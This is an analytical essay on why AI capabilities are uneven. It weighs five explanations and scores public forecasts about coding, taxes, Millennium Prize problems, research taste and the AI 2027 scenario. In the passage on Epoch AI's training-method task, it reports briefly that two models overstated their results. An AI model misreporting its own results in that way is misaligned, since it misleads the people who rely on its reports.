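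A compromise view is that reasoning carries over but familiarity with a particular product doesn't, because nobody can deduce arbitrary details such as where a program keeps its settings. If so, targeted effort should matter most for work that depends on such details.

### A prediction from 2026 spending

Law offers a partial test of the commercial-effort explanation, because companies are paying for lawyers' expertise while few benchmarks cover legal secretaries' work. The explanation implies that AI will improve faster at lawyers' tasks. Task length, ease of checking and tacit knowledge mostly predict the opposite, since filing and scheduling are short, easy to check and easy to explain. Data abundance may also favour the lawyers, because courts publish their opinions and hardly anyone publishes a secretary's procedures, so the test may not separate it from commercial effort.

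Comparing two companies gets around this. Barber and Denain list some partnerships that were public by early 2026, including Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's with the online-shop platform Shopify. A proponent of commercial effort could predict:

> In December 2027, independent testers will give the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI 1,000 new tasks in Benchling and 1,000 in Shopify. Anthropic's score minus OpenAI's will be at least 10 percentage points higher on the Benchling tasks than on the Shopify tasks.

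If Anthropic scores 80% on Benchling and 70% on Shopify, while OpenAI scores 72% and 74%, Anthropic's lead is 8 points on Benchling and −4 points on Shopify. The gap between those leads is 12 points, so the prediction comes true. A company's general lead across all tasks cancels out. So does any feature of the tasks, such as their length or how much people have written about them, if it affects both companies' models equally. The other four explanations therefore give no reason to expect a gap much different from zero.

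With only 200 tasks per product, the gap would have a standard error of up to about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10. With 1,000 tasks per product, the standard error would be about 3 points. Writing 2,000 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $4 million at the market rate.

The main weakness is that partnerships measure effort only indirectly. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help to build environments or tasks, but they don't know the details, and a deal might connect two products without involving any training. Each company could also buy a copy of the other's partner software from an outside seller. The forecaster should ask both companies in early 2027 whether they are training on either product, and call off the test if they won't answer or if both are training on both products.

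## Combined explanations and statements that fit any outcome

Few people who offer one of the five explanations reject the others outright. Karpathy stressed ease of checking in 2025 and added the choices of AI companies in 2026. Wei lists four properties of a task that speed up AI progress, and a clear measure of success is only one of them. They are probably right to combine causes, since no single explanation accounts well for AI's performance in programming, old ciphers and Fijian. But combining causes also gives proponents more ways to adjust their explanation once the result is known.

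### Karpathy's four factors

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives a rough formula for where AI will be unusually good:

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

The formula omits task length and tacit knowledge, and it more or less includes commercial effort twice, because companies pay attention to what is valuable. The wording may not be Karpathy's own. He gave an AI model his recent posts and the transcript of an interview at an event for company founders, and the model wrote the summary containing the formula. He published the summary after reading it and finding no glaring mistakes. In the interview he put the idea more loosely, as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'"

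Taken literally, the formula multiplies its factors, so a single factor near zero brings the result near zero. AI should then never be strikingly good at a task with no economic value, however easy the task is to check, and its success with old ciphers would count against the formula. If the factors are added instead, ease of checking could make up for the lack of economic value, and the success with ciphers would fit. Nobody can run this test without a way to measure the factors.

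Suppose we score each factor from 1 to 10 and say that AI has a spike wherever the product passes 1,000. The scores below are invented, but somebody who already knew the result could defend any of them.

| Factor | AI breaks the ciphers | AI fails to break them |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 9: a wrong key produces gibberish | 7: a short message can have several plausible readings |
| Training attention | 5: companies train hard on code and logic | 2: no company trains on old letters |
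| Data coverage | 6: many books explain how ciphers work | 3: few old ciphers survive with their keys |
| Economic value | 4: general reasoning is worth a lot | 1: nobody pays to read the letters |
| Product | 1,080 | 42 |

No score differs by more than three points between the columns, but the product differs 26-fold. If each of the four scores could be half or double our estimate, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction.

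One of Karpathy's own examples works this way. He kept asking models to simplify microGPT, his very short program for training a language model, and they couldn't do it. He puts this down to training that doesn't reward simplicity. But a machine can easily count the lines of a program and run its tests, so on ease of checking alone this looks like a failed prediction, and training attention rescues it. (Short isn't quite the same as simple, which may be why companies don't reward it.)

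Two other remarks in the interview also make it possible to explain away a failed prediction on nearly any task. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests a council of AI judges for writing. He says of AI's poor taste in code, "The labs just haven't done it yet." That remark fits whether or not AI writes elegant code in 2028, since either result can be explained by whether the labs have done it by then. This doesn't matter much for his audience of founders, who can try a model on their own task and use the formula as a decent checklist.

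### Chess

OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some people took this for general progress. Karpathy's explanation is that somebody at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess to the training data.

That credits both data and company choice, and we can't tell from the improvement which mattered more, because both changed at the same time. The company's choice led to the data, and the data led to the skill, so the two explanations don't really compete here. Economic value fits less well, since cheap chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades and few customers would pay for a language model's chess.

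To separate the effects of the amount of recorded play and the company's attention, we would need two board games with about the same number of recorded games on the web, only one of which the company had deliberately added to its training data. Only the company could tell us which one. If the model played both equally well, allowing for difficulty, the amount of recorded play would be enough to explain its skill. If it played only the added game well, the company's attention would have helped, perhaps by selecting better games.

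Karpathy's formula is loose because nobody has fixed its scores in advance, not because it has four factors. Schaal's index also combines several criteria, but Schaal published the scores in 2025, so nobody can revise them to suit the results. Someone could do the same for Karpathy's formula by scoring 100 tasks on all four factors in January 2027 and publishing the product of the four scores for each task. The prediction would be that AI improves more by December on the top 20 tasks than on the bottom 20, and that the product predicts improvement better than any single factor does. If ease of checking alone predicted it equally well, the other three factors would add nothing.

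### Wei's list and its date

Wei combined just as many factors in a talk to the Stanford AI Club, which Kim (2025) posted on 28 October 2025 (*Key Ideas in AI in 2025*). According to the summary by Fighter's World (*Rationally Understanding AI Capability Limits*), AI should improve fastest on tasks that are digital, easy for people and rich in data, and that have one clear measure of success. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* includes the exception that a clear measure can stand in for data, because a model can then produce its own examples by practising, as the game-playing system AlphaZero did.

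So data and a clear measure are partly substitutes, which makes the rule more definite than a list of helpful factors. Leaving aside ease for people, it comes to roughly this:

$$\text{fast progress} \leftarrow \text{digital} \wedge (\text{plenty of data} \vee \text{one clear measure})$$

AI should improve slowly at a digital task that has neither data nor a measure of performance. "Easy for people" is the odd condition, because competition mathematics is hard for nearly everybody. Wei seems to have meant it only as a rule of thumb.

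Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* argues that Wei needs only one idea, ease of checking, and that this idea also explains why a system that solves olympiad problems fails at translating Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Canada. Burkert and colleagues' translation results suggest that data explain the Tlingit example better, because checking was equally easy for all the languages in their study.

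According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* and *AI in 2025*, another summary of the talk, Wei placed particular tasks roughly as follows:

| Task | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics and coding; translation between major languages | already strong |
| Software development | heavily accelerated |
| AI research | could be automated by 2027 |
| Translation for languages with little text; robotics; traditional crafts | slower |
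| Plumbing and hairdressing | probably very hard for AI |
| Planning a date night that satisfies his girlfriend | impossible (a joke) |

The forecast gives a year only for AI research, so it is mostly a ranking. The year still matters a lot, because if AI companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027, the forecast will look wrong whichever of the four properties somebody blames. The words "could be" and "automated" make the forecast less definite. "Automated" might mean that AI runs the experiments or that nobody at the company needs to decide anything.

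The forecast is a better test of Wei's date than of his factors. Most of the factors favor early progress in AI research, because the work is digital, the literature is large, and many results come with a benchmark score. But there is no quick way to measure whether a research proposal is good, so by Wei's rule, progress on choosing what to research should come late unless there is plenty of data on such choices.

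### Research judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI makes that kind of choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research to answer 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group of three proposals alone, then discussed it with a partner and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion.

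That left 92 pairs. A model reads both proposals and predicts which one the researcher preferred, so random guessing would score 50% on average. Researchers from outside the discussion agreed with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, and the worst scored about 41%.

Even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, because the standard error on 92 pairs is about 5 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring that well would have been roughly 40%. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found that two other new models scored near chance. A test this small could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points since August.

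Models show weak judgement in other tests too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from literature frozen at 2025, with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which work came from AI thought the models' proposals less likely to succeed than the human work. That comparison may favour people, because published papers come from projects that worked out. *TastyBench*, an earlier benchmark, found models bad at predicting which papers would gain citations quickly, though its creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research.

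In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested longer pieces of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that had already seen the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

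In Epoch AI's November trial of its own staff's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

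### Which explanations the weak results count against

On a plain reading, TASTE counts against the task-length and commercial-effort explanations. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it, or 20 minutes per pair. On METR's curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at about 96% of tasks that short. AI companies also badly want to automate their own research, so the commercial-effort explanation predicts success too.

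The other three explanations all seem to imply weak results. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, says its writer had expected judgement on open-ended problems to resist AI because there was little training data, there was no reliable signal to train against, and such judgement needs intuitions that are hard to write down. An article from Anthropic then changed the writer's mind. So the result can't help us choose among those three explanations, but it could still count against the other two.

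There are several objections to this reading, and some of them are good.

**People couldn't do the task in six minutes either.** Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, across all pairs with different scores. Agreement rose clearly above chance only after discussion and among strongly confident researchers. METR bases a task's length on successful attempts, so it's unclear whether choosing between two proposals is a 20-minute task. A reader raised the point about discussion under the LessWrong post of *TASTE*, and one of its creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader thought ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion, and noted that the models had no web search.

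This greatly weakens the case against task length but doesn't remove it. The people did well enough after a short conversation, and extra reasoning helped only Fable 5 consistently.

**The models partly misunderstood what the researchers wanted.** The scoring guide told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Models saw the same guide but often focused on this anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. So some of the shortfall is a failure to follow instructions, which none of the explanations is really about.

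**Companies may want a skill without training for it.** Baig and colleagues describe TASTE as the first benchmark of how well models evaluate AI safety research, so companies may have put little effort into this skill before August. That defence is fair, but it is the same as Karpathy's "yet", and it can be used for as long as companies keep their training secret. If a company announced that it had bought thousands of expert judgements like these and its models' scores then failed to rise, that would count against the explanation.

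**Judgement may be easier to learn than three of the explanations suggest.** *TIGER* (2026) describes models trained to predict which research ideas a person prefers, all starting from the same fairly small open model. Models trained on a PhD researcher's own choices predicted that researcher's preferences on 77% of pairs for one researcher and 80% for the other. Training on the other researcher's choices worked almost as well, at 75% for both. Training on choices made by AI models gave only 46% to 67%.

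Two researchers are a small sample, and predicting what someone likes isn't the same as predicting what will work. Still, the models learned something from human choices that they didn't learn from AI models' choices, and no one had to put it into words. That counts against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge explanation, in which such a skill can be learned only through long practice. The result fits the commissioned-data version of the data-abundance explanation. Defenders of the ease-of-checking explanation could also cite it, because a model that predicts expert preferences can check another model's ideas.

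The opposite-outcome check gives a similar result. Suppose Fable 5 had scored 85% on TASTE. A proponent of data abundance could have pointed to the many published papers and reviews that models train on. A proponent of tacit knowledge could have cited the researchers' scoring guide as evidence that the skill was codified after all. Karpathy had already suggested using AI judges to make soft tasks checkable. The three explanations fit the weak result more naturally than they would have fitted a strong one, so they deserve only a little credit for it.

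Epoch AI's training-method task divides the explanations differently. The task is long, so the task-length explanation implies weak results. It also has a numerical score, which should have helped if ease of checking mattered most. A defender of the ease-of-checking explanation can answer that training experiments are slow and expensive, and so lack one of Wei's five properties. Work by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gives this some support. In August, they had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Perhaps cheap, fast measurement made the difference, but nobody specified beforehand how cheap it had to be.

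The commercial-effort explanation fits the training-method result worst, because better training methods are worth a great deal to AI companies and their own staff know how to look for them. The tacit-knowledge explanation is the only one of the five that clearly implied weak results both in that case and on TASTE. It fits less well with the agents that beat the 28 researchers, unless that kind of research needs no judgement, which someone would have had to say before the result was known.

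### The statements compared

Below are representative statements of the five explanations, followed by the two combined versions, each with answers to the five questions about specific and risky predictions. A date alone doesn't make a forecast a good test of an explanation. The statements by METR, Bricken and Patel, and Wei's forecast about AI research, all have dates, but people who favour a rival explanation could make most of the same forecasts. Measuring the inputs (data, checkers or training effort) before the result is known would tie the result to an explanation.

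| Statement | Date? | Quantity? | Task defined beforehand? | Would a rival disagree? | What would count against it? | Loosest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length: AI does month-long projects (METR) | end of the decade | 167 hours | mostly | no | a horizon well under a month in 2030 | "projects" |
| Ease of checking: AI solves every easily checked problem (Wei's law) | vague | all of them | partly | yes | one solvable problem left unsolved | "solvable"; "in the next few years" |
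| Data abundance: AI automates office tasks (Bricken) | May 2030 | no | no | hardly | AI fails after companies collect the data | "the right kinds of data" (Douglas) |
| Tacit knowledge: AI won't learn on the job as people do until about 2032 (Patel) | 2032, at even odds | no | no | partly | AI does so by 2027 | "any white collar work" |
| Commercial effort: AI lacks taste in code because companies haven't trained it (Karpathy) | no | no | no | partly | nothing, while training stays secret | "haven't done it yet" |
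| Combined: four factors multiplied (Karpathy) | no | no | no | no | nothing, until someone measures the factors | "rough formula" |
| Combined: AI automates AI research (Wei's talk) | 2027 | no | partly | no | companies still need human researchers after 2027 | "could be automated", as summarised |

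## Scoring the public predictions of 2024 and 2025

Most of those statements can't be checked for years, if ever. But people also made many short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2025, and a good number have reached or nearly reached their deadlines. For each, we can ask whether it came true and, separately, whether the result helps us choose between explanations.

A fair scoring procedure has five steps:

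1. Copy the exact words and the date, along with any conditions and the question the forecaster was answering.
2. Fix the resolution criterion. If the forecaster left it open, list the plausible readings before looking up the result, and score each of them.
3. Find a baseline forecast from about the same date.
4. Write down which explanation the forecast rests on, and whether it follows from that explanation or merely fits it.
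5. Score the forecast for accuracy, and only then ask whether the explanation deserves any credit or blame.

The answer to the fourth step is often "several" or "none". If it is "several", a miss doesn't show which part failed. If it is "none", the forecast's score is evidence only about the forecaster and the pace of AI. For example, @chatgpt21 predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts and verdicts by Jessica Taylor. The quoted forecast gives no reason, so the miss doesn't count against any explanation.

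### Doing somebody's taxes

The tax forecasts show why the exact words matter. In June 2025, Patel bet against the computer-use agents that Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken expected by the end of 2026, using taxes as his example. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and an agent would search their email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, chase missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and file the return.

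The transcript of Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* shows that Douglas and Bricken had been more guarded a month earlier. Douglas didn't expect a model to do Patel's taxes "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026, though he thought it could click through TurboTax, a popular tax program. He was sure a model could handle company expense reports by the end of 2026. He would say only that doing the whole tax return by then depended on whether "someone cares about it", meaning that an AI company would have to train a model on the tax code. Patel had already objected to that condition ("That's not a real prediction") and left it out of his own account in June.

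The condition makes the forecast depend on commercial effort. But Douglas also relied on ease of checking, because he argued that computer use differs from programming mainly in being slightly harder to turn into practice with feedback. Patel based his doubts on the scarcity of recordings and the length of the task. So whoever is right, the result can't test any one explanation separately from the others.

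*TaxCalcBench* (July 2025) provides a baseline. It divides tax filing into collecting documents, entering the information and calculating the return, and it tests only the calculation. It found that models still needed conventional tax software to be accurate. In May 2026 the best model still scored in the mid-30s per cent on strict correctness, according to Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question*, although the test gives models no tools. A forecast that models would do the whole job by the end of 2026 was therefore fairly risky.

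Agents that have tools do better. The closest thing to a test of an individual return is *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, which has 55 invented taxpayers whose cases an accountant checked. The agent gets a blank return, official guidance and some of the facts, and has to find out the rest by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what the agent asks. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result in 81.8% of cases, the best of nine models. But a return with the right final result can still contain mistakes, and the best score for getting every key field right was 64.0%, by Claude Opus 5.5, which was unusually bad at medical and dental deductions.

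Professionals already use AI for much of the work. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani et al., 2026) describes a system that engineers from OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. It processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 season, with up to 97% accuracy. Accountants uploaded the documents, corrected the drafts and approved the filings, so it isn't the hands-off agent Patel had in mind.

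The tax work does bear on Douglas's condition, because somebody at an AI company evidently cared about the problem. A defender of his prediction could answer that the engineers built software around a model rather than training the model on the tax code. Douglas also guessed that one person-month would solve the problem. That looks far too low, since Srinivasan and colleagues needed about six weeks and a lot of engineering oversight to get rental properties alone to 90%.

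With less than a month to go, nobody seems to have tested the whole job, including the search through the inbox. Patel dropped the condition about companies caring enough, and without it the forecast will probably fail, because an agent that makes an error in a third of tidy, invented returns isn't reliable. If we keep the condition, a defender can always say that no company cared enough.

There is still time to set a criterion for scoring this forecast. Researchers could take the best models publicly available on 31 December 2026, give them access to the accounts of 100 volunteers during the spring filing season, and have them prepare the volunteers' tax returns. Accountants could then compare these with returns from ordinary paid preparers, without knowing which are which. The forecast would count as correct if the AI returns had at most as many serious errors as the preparers' returns.

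Patel gave an even chance that by 2028 AI could handle his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. Because he gave even odds, either outcome will affect his record little. But he also wrote that the models of 2026 and 2027 would not handle a week-long project involving computer use from start to finish, and that prediction could be proved wrong. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which consists of research questions about American corporate tax, the best model scored 77.64% in September. Models did best on calculations, and none scored above 74% on forms and filings. The benchmark doesn't test chasing a supplier for an invoice, which may be the harder half of Patel's task.

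### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." That puts the deadline at September 2025. In the quoted passage, he doesn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure the 90 percent.

Taylor marks the forecast false "in the relevant sense", and adds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Anthropic has since given a figure for itself. In an October 2026 securities filing, according to Infobae, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. The verdict depends on which code we count:

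| Whose code | Was it 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|
| Everybody's | no |
| Anthropic's | unclear: over 90% a year later, but the filing doesn't settle when it passed 90% |

Amodei named no company, so "the code" most naturally means everyone's code, and on that reading he was wrong. The narrow reading, that he meant only his own company's code, is also awkward because he runs the company. He could know more about its code than any outsider, and he could also tell his engineers to use Claude more.

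Mark Zuckerberg's forecast, from the same collection, is easier to score, at least for people at Meta, who could count how much of the code AI wrote. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain projects inside Meta, not counting autocomplete.

Even if Amodei's forecast had clearly come true, we would have learned little about uneven capability. All five explanations imply early progress in programming, and the quoted forecast doesn't depend on any of them. He also gave no probability, so we can't compute a Brier score.

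### A Millennium problem, eight months late

Aidan McLau did give a probability. In 2024 he wrote that it was likely, "p=.6", that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. None fell in 2025, so his score is

$$(0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.36$$

or 0.92 on the logarithmic scale. Both are worse than he would have got by saying 50%. Somebody who had said 1%, which many mathematicians might have thought generous, would have scored 0.0001.

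Then, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. McLau was eight months early, and he had named a model series that OpenAI had by then replaced. If he had said "an AI system" and "by the end of 2026", his 60% forecast would have scored 0.16.

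Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made the opposite mistake. In an interview with Epoch AI after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, he predicted that AI would solve none of these problems autonomously in the next ten years. He plainly didn't expect anything like these results, though there is some room to argue about whether they were autonomous. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. A human mathematician also worked with the models on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided who should get the money, because its rules predate AI.

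McLau missed by eight months and Litt by more than nine years, but someone scoring their predictions at the end of 2025 would have marked McLau wrong and Litt not yet wrong.

### Marcus's safe prediction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of that year. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen these ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-quality books. Taylor judges the prediction correct, and thinks AI could perhaps do the reading-comprehension task but not four of the ten.

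Marcus's prediction was specific enough to score, but it wasn't risky, because it allowed AI to solve anywhere from zero to four of the tasks. That range covers nearly everything an informed person would have expected by then. Even Brundage, who took the optimistic side, was betting on a date two years later. No result could have contradicted Marcus's bolder-sounding remark that he wouldn't be shocked if AI reliably solved none of the tasks.

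The prediction doesn't follow from any of the five explanations. Given the deadline, someone who favors the data abundance or commercial effort explanation could have made it just as easily. It is also a poor guide to the bet's outcome, because AI has become much better during 2026 at one of the ten tasks, translating published proofs into a form a machine can check.

### The bet on number theory

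Litt also made a bet with much better terms. In March 2025 he wagered against Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, on whether by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Besiroglu (2025) sets out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt judges the quality. Litt told Epoch AI that the ability also had to be repeatable, so one strange counterexample to a big conjecture wouldn't be enough.

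Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds, both sides break even if the chance of success is 25%, so Litt put the chance lower than that and Besiroglu higher.

Litt wrote in February 2026 that he now expected to lose his bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, more than three years before the deadline. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, no AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but OpenAI had just announced its solutions to ten major problems, and Litt expected the rest to follow very soon.

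Litt's concession settled the bet, but a strict scorer might still call the event undecided as of August. OpenAI put the cost of each solution below $2,000, far under the $100,000 limit, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. At $2,000 per attempt and one success in 50, each solution would really cost $100,000. Later results, above all the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, make Litt's concession look sensible, since he had told Epoch AI that the demand for repeatability would hardly matter if a model proved that hypothesis.

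The bet is harder to connect to an explanation. In a July 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Litt listed the likely obstacles to AI doing good research alone: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. These obstacles involve task length, ease of checking and data abundance, so losing the bet doesn't show which of them he had overrated.

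In the Epoch AI interview, however, he said the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months, and that he wouldn't be surprised to see good mathematical research once they could do software projects on that scale. This comes close to predicting that models would manage long software projects before good mathematical research, or at about the same time. The mathematics came first, while METR's time horizons for software were still far short of six months, so task length was probably not the main obstacle in mathematics.

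Litt says he misjudged the bet because he assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that it would need most of a mathematician's skills. In his view, the models are so far ahead of people in some respects that they can do without many of those skills, and their best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had meant the bet as a proxy for whether AI would be better than people at mathematical research generally, but decided before conceding that it was a very poor proxy.

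### How the AI 2027 group graded itself

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of *AI 2027* by estimating, for each numerical prediction, how fast actual progress had been compared with the scenario. A score of 100% means progress was on schedule, and 50% means it was half as fast. For a scenario with dozens of predictions, this method keeps a lot of information that a count of hits and misses would lose.

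OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

Overall, the group puts progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group prefers to average within each category first, since it considers computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That choice is a judgement call, though it makes the predictions look less accurate.

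Another score is ambiguous because the group published a graph with a mistake in it. The time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model. The group reports both figures. The first is the fair score for the published forecast, while the second is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

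Its verdicts on the qualitative predictions are looser. It finds most of them on schedule, but the standard is often whether a passage seems "broadly accurate". It admits that one passage about companies writing down how their models should behave was already true when the scenario came out. According to another passage, there would be no more incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the group couldn't decide whether that counted, because users had partly provoked it.

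One qualitative prediction in the scenario bears on uneven capability. The leading company concentrates on AI research, so its model is good at many things but great at helping with that research. This prediction is based on commercial effort. The group judges that AI helped a good deal with coding in 2025 but much less with the rest of AI research, so the effort seems to have worked only in part.

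If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's year of runaway progress would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or a little later once the group allows for slower growth in computing and staff. The next grading may find progress at least as far behind. To match the scenario, the time horizon at 80% reliability would have to reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and METR's figure of 27 hours for public models is at the easier level of 50%.

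### Two years of "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is best known for arguing that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027. A scorecard that appeared at the two-year mark covers eight of its main predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
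| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | on track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | on track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | on track, ahead of schedule |
| Open models fall away, and American companies keep a lasting lead | wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | open |
| The US government starts its own AI project by 2027 or 2028 | open |
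| Runaway progress in 2027–29; superintelligence in the 2030s | too early (two predictions) |

The grader, who runs a website devoted to the scores and used an AI model to help with research and drafting, explains the judgement calls. The most important one is about open models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner could have meant only that the best models would stay private, and they have. The grader instead scored the stronger claim that a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024, partly because its policy advice about guarding secrets depends on that claim. On that reading the prediction missed, because the best open models were only three to six months behind by mid-2026. One reader agreed that it was a miss but not a clear one, because investors still pay so much for the lead that private models hold.

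The first verdict is more doubtful. It relies on benchmark scores of around 80% in professional tasks and programming, but in Epoch AI's trials no model did any of the group's ordinary tasks to the standard expected of an employee. Epoch AI's staff are probably not typical graduates, so this doesn't show that the prediction failed. But a grader who started from the trials instead of the benchmarks would probably have marked the prediction "open".

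The grader also wrote down what would change each verdict, which most scorecards don't include. The verdict on open models, for instance, would go back to "open" if the gap widened beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

### What biases a ledger

Collections like these are useful, but they share some biases.

People tend to collect memorable forecasts. Taylor calls hers a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Her results fit that warning. Of the 12 forecasts she grades about 2025, nine were too high, one (her own) was too low, one was partly right, and one, from Marcus, was correct. In the AI Digest survey, where everyone answered the same questions, the median forecasts were mostly about right or too low, so Taylor's list is weak evidence that people in general overestimated AI in 2025.

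**Authors grade themselves.** The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has made predictions every year since 2018 and published a verdict on each, which removes the first bias. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits earn half a point. The gap was much larger for the ten predictions it made in 2025. Two were hits and five were partial hits, so the success rate is 20% without the half points and 45% with them. The report advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion, and prints the reasoning for every verdict so that others can disagree.

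**People often choose the scoring criteria late.** By the time anyone asked whose code Amodei had meant, his supporters and critics both knew which answer suited them. Listing the possible readings and scoring them all, as in the second step of the procedure, doesn't solve this problem, but it lets readers see how the choice of reading affects the score.

Scoring by deadline penalizes predictions that come true late but not those that come true early. The State of AI Report finds that its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. That counted as a miss, though it later came true. The report reasonably defends this rule by arguing that a forecast must be able to fail by a set date.

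But the rule is lenient toward cautious predictions. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A literal scorer would have to pass the 2026 prediction, since AI can make small discoveries. Yet OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution that year, so it had badly underestimated its own models.

Asking for probabilities at several dates helps. For example, one forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2025, 75% by the end of 2026 and 85% by the end of 2027, while another gives 1%, 3% and 6%. If AI first solves one in 2026, the second forecaster has the better Brier score on the 2025 question, 0.0001 against 0.36, where lower is better. Over all three dates, the first averages 0.15 and the second 0.61, which much better reflects who understood the situation.

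### Why a good record says little about the explanation

A good record is mainly evidence about the forecaster. A rough calculation shows how little it does for the forecaster's explanation.

Imagine a forecaster who favours the ease-of-checking explanation and gets eight out of ten forecasts right. If the explanation is true, she should get about 80% right. If it is false, she might still get 70% by extending trend lines and talking to people at AI companies. Eight successes are then only 1.3 times as probable if the explanation is true:

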